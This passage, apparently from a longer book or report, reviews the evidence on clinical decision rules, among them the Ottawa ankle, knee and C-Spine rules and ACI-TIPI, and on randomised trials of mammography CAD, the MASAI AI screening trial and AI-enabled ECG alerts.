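### Deriving the ankle rules

The work began at two university hospitals, where doctors examined 750 adults with injured ankles and recorded 32 findings for each before the X-ray. *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) also measured how reliably doctors agreed on each finding, since a sign they can't agree on is useless in a rule. The first version of the rules called for an ankle X-ray if the patient had pain near the malleoli and at least one of the following: age 55 or older, tenderness at the back edge or tip of a malleolus, or inability to bear weight. All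 70 significant malleolar fractures occurred in patients who met these criteria. The specificity was 40.1%, and using the criteria would have cut ankle X-rays by 36%.

A perfect score at this stage proves little, because the team had chosen the rule to fit those 70 fractures. They therefore tested it on 1,032 new patients, revised it, and tested the revision on 453 more, as reported in *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries*. They needed the last group because they had adjusted the rule to fit the 1,032 patients. The revision, which dropped the age criterion and one of the foot bones, caught all 69 fractures in the last group, but this result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 4%.

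Stiell's team insisted on 100% sensitivity because they assumed that doctors would accept nothing less. They were probably right. When Canadian emergency doctors answered a survey about possible rules for head and neck injuries, 52% wanted the head rule to catch every serious injury and 67% wanted the same of the neck rule. Justin Morgenstern, a Canadian emergency doctor, objects to the 100% target in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023). A different cut-off would have had a sensitivity of 96% and spared many more patients an X-ray, and he doubts that occasionally missing a minor ankle fracture would matter much. He would have left the choice to doctors and their patients.

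### One hospital, then eight

*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* reports that ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first hospital to adopt the rules. X-ray use did not rise again over the next twelve months. Among patients without a fracture, those who had no X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department and their care cost $62, compared with 116 minutes and $173 for those who were X-rayed. The two groups were about equally satisfied (95% and 96%).

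This was the hospital where the rules were developed, and enthusiasm there might have contributed to the result. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) covered eight Canadian hospitals, some in towns of 10,000 people and others in cities of up to 3 million. More than 200 doctors took part. Each hospital got a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and two posters, and the doctors could still order any X-ray they wanted. The team compared adults who came with ankle injuries in a year before the lecture with those who came in a year after it, 12,777 patients in all.

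| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle X-ray | 82.8% | 60.9% |
| Ankle and foot X-rays | 21.8% | 9.2% |
| No X-ray at all | 8.4% | 21.7% |

Use of ankle X-rays fell at every hospital, but the share of patients who had no X-ray at all rose by only 13 percentage points because more patients had only a foot X-ray. Among patients without a fracture, those who had no X-ray left after 54 minutes and their care cost $70, compared with 87 minutes and $162 for those who had one. Sparing 13 more patients in every hundred an X-ray therefore saves an average of about 4 minutes and $12 per patient with an ankle injury. Some of the difference between the two groups may reflect milder injuries among those who had no X-ray. Still, the lecture and posters cost very little, and ankle injuries are extremely common.

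The team telephoned patients ten days later to check for missed fractures. Doctors had missed a fracture in 7 of 1,301 patients who had no X-ray (0.5%) and in 3 of 732 who had one (0.4%). The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases without an X-ray. All ten patients healed without lasting effects and nobody sued. The 0.5% rate is low, but the trial had no comparison hospitals and no count of missed fractures from the year before, so it cannot show whether doctors missed more or fewer than before.

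The doctors sometimes overruled the rules, occasionally with good reason. On the forms they filled in, about 5% of patients, or roughly 245 people, had an X-ray that the rules did not call for. Doctors found six important fractures among these patients, about one for every 40 exceptions. The rules missed them mostly because the ankle was too swollen for anyone to feel the bone properly. Meehl's argument for overruling a formula in rare and obvious cases fits these cases well, since a doctor who cannot feel the bone cannot supply the rule's main input.

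This sequence became a model because each study removed a doubt that the previous one had left. The team tested the rule on new patients because it might have fit the first ones by luck. They then measured X-ray use at a hospital that had adopted the rule, since doctors might ignore even an accurate one. Finally, they went to eight hospitals, since the rule might work only where its inventors were on hand to promote it. CAD's makers had done only the equivalent of the first two steps when Medicare began to pay for it. Stiell's team also gave some credit to the rule's simplicity, suggesting that busy doctors can use a plain answer of "X-ray" or "no X-ray" more easily than a probability of fracture.

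The Ottawa researchers repeated this sequence of studies for knee injuries. *Implementation of the Ottawa Knee Rule for the Use of Radiography* (1997) reported that the rule caught all 58 fractures. Among patients without a fracture, those who were not X-rayed left about half an hour sooner than those who were.

### Necks and heads

A missed neck fracture can paralyse the patient, so doctors have much more reason to be cautious with necks than with ankles. Patients may lie for hours in a rigid collar waiting for a neck X-ray, but more than 98% of these X-rays show no injury. Stiell's team derived the Canadian C-Spine Rule, named for the cervical spine in the neck, from 8,924 patients and validated it on 8,283 others. In 2009, *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, by Stiell, Clement and colleagues, reported a stronger kind of trial than the team had run for ankles.

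In a cluster trial, researchers matched 12 emergency departments in pairs by how often they imaged necks, then randomly assigned one of each pair to adopt a decision rule for neck imaging. They randomised whole departments rather than patients because a doctor who has learned the rule for one patient cannot forget it for the next. The six adopting departments agreed on a policy and held a teaching session. Their imaging departments also refused to process a request until the doctor had ticked the rule's criteria or given a reason for overriding it.

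Among 11,824 alert and stable patients, imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% in the adopting departments and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% in the others. The two changes differ by 14.5 points. That probably overstates the effect, because the adopting departments happened to start 9 points higher and some movement back towards the average was likely. However, that movement would only have brought the two rates closer together, and they crossed. The final rates differ by 5.6 points, and the true effect probably lies between 5.6 and 14.5 points.

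No hospital missed an important neck injury. At the adopting departments, the rule flagged all 23 such injuries that the team could check. That is too small a number to be reassuring alone, but across all the team's studies the rule's sensitivity was 99.7% in 380 injured patients. The effect on imaging also lasted after the researchers removed the reminders. They kept counting for another year without telling the hospitals, and the imaging rate stayed at 53.1% in the adopting departments while it rose to 61.7% in the others.

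The neck rule was harder to use than the ankle rules. Doctors interpreted it correctly for 83% of patients, compared with 97% for the ankle rules. The X-ray technicians who had to turn back incomplete requests were not always comfortable doing so.

The team next tested the Canadian CT Head Rule, which aims to reduce CT scans after minor head injuries, in another cluster trial of 12 hospitals. Scanning instead rose in both groups, and somewhat more in the group with the rule. Morgenstern, who reviews this trial, also describes a study in which ten hospitals received teaching sessions on the ankle rules. The doctors liked the sessions, but the number of X-rays did not fall.

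| Share of patients imaged | With the rule or teaching | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle X-rays, eight hospitals (1995) | 83% → 61% | none |
| Ankle X-rays, teaching sessions (1999) | 73% → 78% | 75% → 65% |
| Neck imaging (2009) | 62% → 53% | 53% → 59% |
| Head CT (2010) | 63% → 76% | 68% → 74% |

Morgenstern concludes that the head rule may do harm, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.16). The trial shows only that the rule failed to reduce scanning. His account of what happens outside trials is more persuasive. Researchers designed the rule for patients who had lost consciousness, were confused or had amnesia. He says doctors now apply it to anyone who falls, and because it counts age over 65 as a risk, they scan older people whom it never covered.

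The 1999 result shows how much it matters how a rule is introduced, because the same rule had cut ankle X-rays by a quarter in eight hospitals. A hospital that checks only a rule's accuracy could therefore adopt a very good one without changing clinical practice.

### A probability printed on the ECG

Many patients with chest pain are not having a heart attack, and emergency doctors must quickly decide who can go home. The acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI) is a formula for this decision. It combines the patient's age and sex, whether they have chest or left arm pain and whether it is their main complaint, and the computer's measurements of the ECG. The electrocardiograph then prints the probability that the patient has acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

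Harry Selker and colleagues tested it on 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments, in *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998). The machines printed the score in some months and withheld it in others. The effect was clearest for patients without ischaemia whose doctors were residents working without supervision:

| Where the resident sent the patient | Score withheld | Score printed |
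|---|---|---|
| Coronary care unit | 14% | 10% |
| Ward with heart monitoring | 39% | 31% |
| Home | 45% | 56% |

The score did not make care less safe. In the hospitals with ample coronary care or monitoring beds, doctors admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to one of those units, with or without the score. Hospitals with many coronary care beds sent home 52% of patients without ischaemia when doctors had the score and 49% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The team estimated that using the score nationally could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary admissions a year. That is about 3% of the 6 million Americans who come to emergency departments with such symptoms, so the estimate depends on this uncertain three-point difference. The finding for unsupervised residents is better supported, and it agrees with the ECG experiments in which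 printed advice helped less experienced doctors.

The result did not hold in rural hospitals. Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, including Selker, repeated the trial at 11 sites in rural Colorado, none with a resident cardiologist (*Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, 2006). Of the patients without acute ischaemia, doctors sent home 53.2% when the score was not printed and 51.2% when it was. The study had 1,861 patients, enough to detect a large change in that group but not a small one. The newer machines printed the score on a second copy of the ECG, and on several occasions the doctor saw only the first. Staff also sometimes skipped the score altogether.

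According to Relias Media's *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED*, ACI-TIPI is available for most electrocardiographs in American emergency departments. But availability is weak evidence of use, as the second sheet of paper in Colorado shows. This also applies to scores built into records systems, such as Epic's sepsis score.

### What doctors say they use

In *Emergency physicians' attitudes toward and use of clinical decision rules for radiography* (1998), Ian Graham and colleagues surveyed Canadian emergency doctors. More than 95% of the 232 who replied said they used the ankle rules. In 2001 Graham's team published a survey of emergency doctors in five countries. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reviews this survey and others. The table gives its figures by country. The Canadian figures for the ankle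 rules are medians of three surveys.

| | Had heard of the ankle rules | Said they usually used them | Had heard of the knee rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99% | 82% | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 73% | 29% |
| United States | 96% | 31% | 53% |
| France | 69% | 31% | 12% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% | 9% |

In Spain, the main problem was that few doctors knew of the rules. American doctors were almost as likely as Canadian doctors to have heard of them, but only about a third of the Americans who knew of them used them regularly, compared with four-fifths in Britain. More publicity would therefore have achieved little in the United States.

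Doctors who say they use a rule may not follow it. The ten hospitals with teaching sessions were also Canadian, and their results came out a year after Graham's first survey. Doctors there X-rayed 78% of ankles, but would have X-rayed about 60% if they had followed the rules as closely as doctors in the 1995 trial. *A multifaceted strategy for implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* describes two emergency departments where doctors either did not use the rules or applied them very unevenly, although the rules were well known internationally. Ania Syrowatka studied the question with written cases in her thesis, *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians’ Radiography Decisions* (2012). Canadian emergency doctors gave the most weight to the findings in the rule, but moderate weight to findings outside it. A doctor who does this can honestly report using the rules and still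 order many X-rays that following them would have avoided.

For other rules the gap runs the opposite way. Kharel's team reviewed 39 studies and separated what doctors reported from what auditors found in patients' notes:

| Median share using the rule | Doctors' own reports | Findings in patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules | 57% | 59% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 56% | 71% |
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 28% | 53% |
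| Ottawa knee rule | 18% | 58% |

The two columns probably differ on the knee rule because they measure different things, rather than because doctors understated their use of it. The reported figures come from surveys and count only doctors who use the rule most of the time. For the right-hand column, auditors looked for notes of the findings that the rule requires, such as where the knee was tender. A careful doctor would record many of these even without knowing the rule. The doctors and hospitals also differed, and the 58% is based on only 303 patients.

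Neither column is a good measure of reliance on a rule. A fall in X-rays or a check of each decision against the rule is better evidence. In Stiell's own trials, doctors followed the ankle rules in 95% of cases and the knee rule in 93%. So doctors will follow even the little-known knee rule when their hospital emphasizes it.

### Why doctors leave a rule aside

In Graham's 2001 survey, 17% of respondents thought that using rules made a lawsuit more likely. The fear is understandable, because a patient might sue over a fracture that was missed because nobody took an X-ray, but nobody sues over an unnecessary X-ray. The trials are somewhat reassuring, since none of the ten fractures missed in 1995 led to litigation. Rules can also protect a doctor who follows them, though only 43% of respondents in the 1998 survey believed that they guard against complaints. Morgenstern worries that if a doctor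 departs from a rule for a good reason, a lawyer can present the score as the standard of care.

The trials give little support to another reason doctors cite, that patients expect an X-ray. Patients insisted on one in 0.5% of cases in the 1995 ankle trial and in only two cases in the neck trial. Stiell's team thought that an explanation and a printed instruction sheet were essential to keeping patients satisfied, so these results may not hold for doctors who provide neither.

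Forgetting is a more serious obstacle to using the rules than doctors realise. When Jamie Brehaut and colleagues surveyed Canadian emergency doctors in 2005, 89% called the ankle rules easy to remember, yet most could not correctly recall every component. In a test of the knee rule cited by Kharel's team, only 2% of doctors answered all five questions correctly. Another 79% got just one wrong, but one mistake is enough to make a short rule unreliable. In the 1995 trial, the most common errors were ignoring tenderness on the inner side of the ankle and feeling too little of the bone on the outer side, where some fractures appear 5 or 6 centimetres above the tip. Only 60% of doctors called the more complicated neck rule easy to remember. The imaging form in the neck trial addressed this problem by showing doctors the criteria as they made their decision.

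Another objection to rules was that they limited doctors' autonomy. Small minorities in 2001 called rules too simplistic (15%) or too rigid (13%), but in the 1998 survey, doctors who rejected the charge of "cookbook medicine" were more likely to use the ankle rules often. These beliefs may well affect use, though doctors who have never tried a rule may also find it easier to dismiss.

Relying too much on a rule also has risks. Morgenstern describes trainees who press only on the spots that the ankle rules list, and so can miss a fracture of the fibula just below the knee, which a twisted ankle sometimes causes. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but the error resembles that of readers who cleared a mammogram because CAD had not marked it.

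### How patients rate a doctor who uses an aid

Doctors may also fear that consulting an aid makes them look less competent. In *Patients derogate physicians who use a computer-assisted diagnostic aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students imagined being patients with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in the leg. Each read about a visit to a doctor who used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or one from a prestigious medical centre, and then rated the doctor, mainly on diagnostic ability.

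In *Diagnostic aids and overall physician ratings*, Karnopp, Morrison and Shaffer (2008) report that the students gave doctors who used a computer aid lower ratings for diagnostic ability, professionalism and overall satisfaction. Doctors who asked a human expert for help were not marked down in the same way, so the students objected to the computer rather than to the doctor's need for help.

In later experiments by Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, published as *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (2013), people again preferred doctors who decided alone or consulted a colleague to those who used a computer aid. But they were less likely to blame a doctor for a bad outcome if the doctor had used an aid, according to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013). A doctor worried about lawsuits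 could see that as a reason to use an aid.

Students reading a page of text are a poor substitute for patients in pain. Shaffer told American Medical News (2013) that the students may have trusted the doctor less than real patients would, because they saw no white coat or diplomas on the wall. She also expected older people to react more strongly than students, who grew up with computers. The real patients in Ottawa were as satisfied without an X-ray as with one, but their doctors used the rule from a card or from memory, so the examination looked ordinary and patients had little reason to object.

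### Rules without proof

The most important reason for refusing a rule is doubt that it beats a doctor's own judgement, and for most rules that doubt is justified. Morgenstern lists six rules, or combinations of rules and tests, for which a controlled trial has shown a benefit, including the ankle, knee and neck rules. He lists 31 common ones without such a trial, and warns that both lists may be incomplete. Some rules have hardly any evidence behind them. Morgenstern had used a score for the risk of HIV after a needle injury on many patients before he looked for its origin and found no study behind it. He also could find no validation of Ranson's score for pancreatitis, which is decades old.

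Few studies compare decision rules with unaided doctors. A review by David Schriger and colleagues covered 131 studies of decision aids published in a leading emergency medicine journal from 1998 to 2015. Only 15 compared the aid with doctors' judgement, and the aid did better in two of them. Another review, by Sanders and colleagues, covered 25 rules and found none that beat doctors on both sensitivity and specificity. In most comparisons, rules and doctors did about equally well. Where they differed, the rule usually either missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms, or missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms.

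Even the ankle rules show this trade-off. In one study, the rules had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 26%, while residents' own judgement scored 82% and 68%. The eight hospitals of 1995 took far fewer X-rays with the rules, although these figures imply that switching from judgement to the rules would lead to many more. The difference arises because doctors do not act on their judgement. If about 15% of ankle patients have a fracture, a hospital that X-rays 83% of ankle patients spares only about a fifth of those without a fracture, far fewer than doctors could clear if they trusted their own examination. With the rules, that share rose to nearly half. Morgenstern calls the ankle rules insulting, since anyone knows to press on a bone to see whether it hurts. He is right that they contain little new knowledge, but they were valuable because they gave doctors permission to use what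 they already knew.

He is less convincing when he argues that a rule built from the findings doctors consider important can hardly outperform those doctors. In the studies that followed Meehl, formulas often did so just by weighing the same facts consistently.

He also complains that a number can look more certain than the evidence behind it. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for people who have fainted, had a sensitivity of 96% to 98% in its developers' studies. Later groups found about 90%, and one found 74%. In a study that found 89%, most of the patients who came to harm had done so while still in the emergency department, where doctors would have noticed without a rule. Without those patients, sensitivity was 69%. Phone calculators display the HEART score, used for patients with chest pain, with no margin of error, although two doctors who assess the same patient arrive at the same total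 only 29% to 46% of the time.

A good rule can also be wrong for a particular hospital. PECARN is a set of criteria for deciding which children with a head injury need a CT scan. After adopting it, an American department cut its scanning rate for these children from 21% to 15%. In an Italian department, the rate went from 7.3% to 8.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Morgenstern estimates that he and his colleagues scan less than a tenth as many children as the Italians did, and he expects PECARN would only make them scan more.

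## Randomised trials of mammography CAD and later AI readers

Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues published a large British randomised trial of CAD in October 2008, ten years after the FDA approved ImageChecker. By then, American radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare screens. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, a practice that ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* describes as standard in at least 12 European countries. British readers were scarce, so the trial tested whether one reader with CAD could find as many cancers as two without it.

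### One reader with CAD against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. The team randomised whole batches of films in a ratio of 28:1:1 (Gilbert, 2008, *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update*). Staff read the films in the large group once with two readers and once with a single reader and CAD, and read those in each small group only one way. Each small group had about 1,000 women and would contain only about eight cancers, so these groups were presumably there to check that using both procedures did not change how readers behaved.

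In the large group, each woman's result under one method forms a matched pair with her result under the other:

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The 227 cancers are those that at least one method found. Both methods must have found 170 of them (199 + 198 − 227), so the two readers found 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader with CAD found 28 that the two readers missed. Only these 57 cancers can show a difference between the methods, which is why matching is so efficient. If each method had been tested on a separate group, an equally precise comparison would have needed nearly 400,000 women.

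Gilbert's team designed an equivalence trial, which aims to show that two methods differ too little to matter. Finding a difference that could be due to chance does not show this, since a very small trial would almost always find one. The margin of error also has to be narrow. Here it was about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the trial ruled out a large drop in cancers detected but not a drop of one in 20. The increase in recalls was clearer. The single reader with CAD recalled about 140 more women and found one fewer cancer.

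AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reported this result alongside Fenton's registry study from the year before, in which CAD had done badly. The registries compared single readers with and without CAD, but Gilbert's trial had no group of films read by one unaided person, so CAD's own contribution can only be inferred. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* reports that double reading finds 4% to 13% more cancers than single reading. If that held in the trial, one unaided reader would have found 176 to 191 of the 227 cancers, and CAD would have added 7 to 22.

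That would be a real gain, but American registries found none. Differences between British and American readers may explain this. British readers recalled 3% to 4% of women, while those in the American registries recalled 8% to 13%. A reader who recalls few women dismisses more doubtful spots, and a correct prompt on one of them can change the decision. An American reader who already recalls one woman in ten has less to gain. British screening readers also have to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, whereas American rules require 960 in two years, so the British may have been better at telling true prompts from false ones. In addition, the trial did not count cancers that both methods missed, so its figures of about 87% are not comparable with the registries' sensitivities. NEJM Clinician rightly called the implications for American practice unclear.

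An earlier British study was less favourable to CAD. Ridley's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* reports that, among 6,111 women, CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, while a second reader raised it by 8.2%. At the detection rate in Gilbert's trial, about 50 cancers would be found among that many women, so the difference is three or four cancers, and Gilbert's result deserves more weight.

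The trial American radiologists needed would have randomly assigned women to a single reader with or without CAD. The radiologist Matthew Gromet, whose before-and-after study favoured CAD, said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that including single reading without CAD would be "ethically difficult". His worry makes sense in a practice that had been reading films twice. But elsewhere in the United States, one unaided reader had been normal care until Medicare began paying for CAD, and nobody had shown that it was worse.

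Gilbert's result had little time to influence practice. The trial used film, which digital mammography was replacing, and according to the British cost analysis described earlier, one reader with CAD cost more than two readers.

### How MASAI divided the work

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) also used double reading as its comparison, but its software did more than CAD, deciding how many people would read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites; 172 women declined. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

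In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms.

| Score | Readers | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | no |
| 8 or 9 | one | yes |
| 10 | two | yes |

The program also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists saw the score before they read the mammogram, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on, which they were supposed to do at the end. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the comparison group.

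Hernström's team deliberately showed the score first to create what they call a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert when scores were high. Readers in the British CAD experiments had done something similar without being told to, when they took an unmarked film as reassurance. The danger of missing a cancer is also the same, because a mammogram with a low score now goes to a single reader who expects to find nothing.

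The radiologists often used their own judgement when scores were extra-high, recalling only 38.9% of these women despite their instructions.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
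| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The last three rows come from the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in January 2026. They give interval cancers as rates, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, from which the counts follow.)

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, and the extra cancers account for 76 of those recalls. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

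The gain was 20% among the first 80,000 women and seems to have grown later in the trial. Hernström's team suggest that the radiologists may have trusted the program more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. If so, the radiologists' feedback was one-sided, because a wrongly low score can take two years to be discovered.

### What the interval cancers add

Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed anyone, can raise a screening programme's detection rate, and it also inflates sensitivity. If AI had found 76 harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, because every harmless cancer counts as a correct detection. Catching dangerous cancers earlier should lower the interval cancer rate, whereas finding harmless ones does not.

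The researchers therefore made the interval cancer rate their main outcome and tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. A method that saves nearly half the reading is worth having even if it is only as safe as two readers. The margin was 20%, so AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly.

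Some reports overstated the evidence. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* stated that AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancers by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) attributed the 12% reduction to AI. The difference was 11 fewer women with interval cancers, which could easily be due to chance. At these interval cancer rates, a trial would need nearly 1.2 million women to have a four in five chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

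The trial has not yet shown why more cancers were diagnosed in the AI group. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in that group, at screening or in the following two years, and 355 in the comparison group. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, 65 more cancers are still growing undetected in the comparison group, and radiologists should find most of them at the next screening round. If those cancers never appear, the extra diagnoses in the AI group were overdiagnosis.

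The types of cancer found suggest both benefit and overtreatment. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the slowest-growing grade. But AI found no more low-grade DCIS than two readers did, and more than half of the extra DCIS was high-grade. AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 found by two readers. Among the interval cancers, 38 in the AI group were larger than 2 cm or had spread into nearby tissue, compared with 48 in the two-reader group. I expect that some women were helped and others were treated unnecessarily, but we can only learn the proportions from the next screening round.

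Against the trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These tumours can be faint on a mammogram, so the AI might have given them low scores that reassured the readers, as missing prompts did with CAD. But Hernström's team cite a study of stored cases in which lobular cancers did not tend to get low scores, and the difference may also be due to chance.

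Nobody yet knows whether screening with AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. Deaths take many years to accumulate, and MASAI has two years of follow-up. Its results also come from one make of mammography machine, one version of one program, and a country where radiologists recall only 2% of women.

### Other screening trials

By early 2026 several programmes in Sweden and Denmark had introduced AI, largely because they were short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Some of their evidence came from matched comparisons like Gilbert's. In one, Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI with one radiologist did as well as two radiologists. In that study of 55,581 women and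 a smaller Hungarian one, a single reader with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. Hernström's team think the difference may be due to the software, or to MASAI's radiologists seeing the scores and marks as they read.

Studies on stored mammograms continue to suggest even larger reductions in reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Michael Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A randomised trial in Norway is now comparing ordinary double reading with reading by AI plus one or two radiologists. It aims to enrol 150,000 women, according to the listing on Syfrah.

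England started a still larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. The £10 million project will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Recruitment had begun by 4 December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). English women wait three years between screens, longer than Swedish women, so they have more interval cancers, which should make a difference easier to detect.

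ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial published at the end of November, used an AI program to pick out women who might have a cancer that their mammogram did not show. The program assessed 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The researchers then randomised 1,315 of these women to ordinary screening or an offer of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is more sensitive but too expensive to give everyone.

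Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that, over 27 months, late detection was more than five times as common without MRI as with it (26.1 against 4.8 per 1,000 women). Late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. One woman avoids it for every 47 offered MRI. This large difference rests on only about 17 women with late detection in the group without MRI and 3 in the group with it.

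This design avoids the problem that made CAD fail, because the woman gets a better test and no radiologist has to believe a mark on a mammogram that looks normal. But every woman in the randomised comparison had a high AI score, so the trial measured the effect of MRI on such women, not whether AI selects them better than a simpler criterion such as breast density. The researchers argue that AI does select better, because MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in their trial and 4.1 in DENSE, an earlier trial of MRI for women with extremely dense breasts. The comparison is suggestive, but the trials enrolled different women in different countries.

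### CAD and MASAI's AI compared

| | CAD | AI in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% with CAD, 87.3% without (Lehman) | 80.5% with AI, 73.8% with two readers |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 157 (Fenton, 2007) | about 1 |
| Marks | two to four false ones per woman | only on mammograms scoring 8 or more |
| Degree of suspicion | not shown | score for each mammogram and each mark |
| Role | second look for a lone reader | chooses one reader or two, then offers a second look |
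| Evidence before wide use | stored cases and reader tests | matched comparisons and early MASAI results |

Sensitivities can be compared only within a column, because Lehman followed women for at most a year and the Swedish team followed them for two.

Much of the improvement comes from how developers build the software. Retson and Eghtedari (2023), in *Expanding Horizons*, explain that CAD's programmers had to define what a suspicious spot looks like, and that ImageChecker trained on only several hundred cases. Newer programs learn the distinguishing features from thousands of examples or more. Retson and Eghtedari also think that radiologists disengaged from CAD partly because it didn't show how suspicious each mark was. With a score, a radiologist can spend longer on a mark rated 95 than on one rated 30, whereas all CAD prompts looked equally urgent.

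AI readers still raise false alarms. The program gave 3,800 women a score of 10, and even if every cancer found in the AI group had been among them, only one in 11 would have had cancer. That is still far better than CAD, where about two marks in a thousand were correct.

MASAI reduced the reading workload by dropping the second reader, but most American practices never had one. For them, the relevant question is whether one reader does better with the software than without it, and that remains open, as it did after Gilbert's trial.

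### ECG alerts and patient outcomes

Newer ECG programs look for conditions that doctors cannot reliably see on the tracing, so doctors cannot check the results in the usual way, by reading the tracing themselves. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues reported the EAGLE trial of one such program in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The program estimates from an ordinary ECG whether the heart pumps too little blood with each beat, a condition that doctors confirm with ultrasound and can treat with drugs.

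The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams, who cared for 22,641 adults, to receive the program's results or not. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients whose teams got the results and 1.6% of the others. Total use of ultrasound was only slightly higher with the results (19.2% against 18.2%), because the extra scans went mainly to patients with a positive result. Only half of those patients had a scan. Roughly two in five of those scanned had a weak heart, so the doctors who ignored a positive result were disregarding useful information. EAGLE measured diagnoses, and did not show that the patients lived longer or felt better.

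*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. In the alert group, an AI program warned the doctor when it classified a patient's ECG as showing a high risk of death. After 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the comparison group had died, a relative reduction of 17% (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%). Nearly all of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care if their doctors got the warning.

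CAD and the older ECG programs never had this kind of evidence. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the doctor learns only that something is wrong from the message, and the confidence interval comes close to including no effect. Hospitals with fewer intensive care beds, or with doctors who already get too many alerts, might see a much smaller effect.

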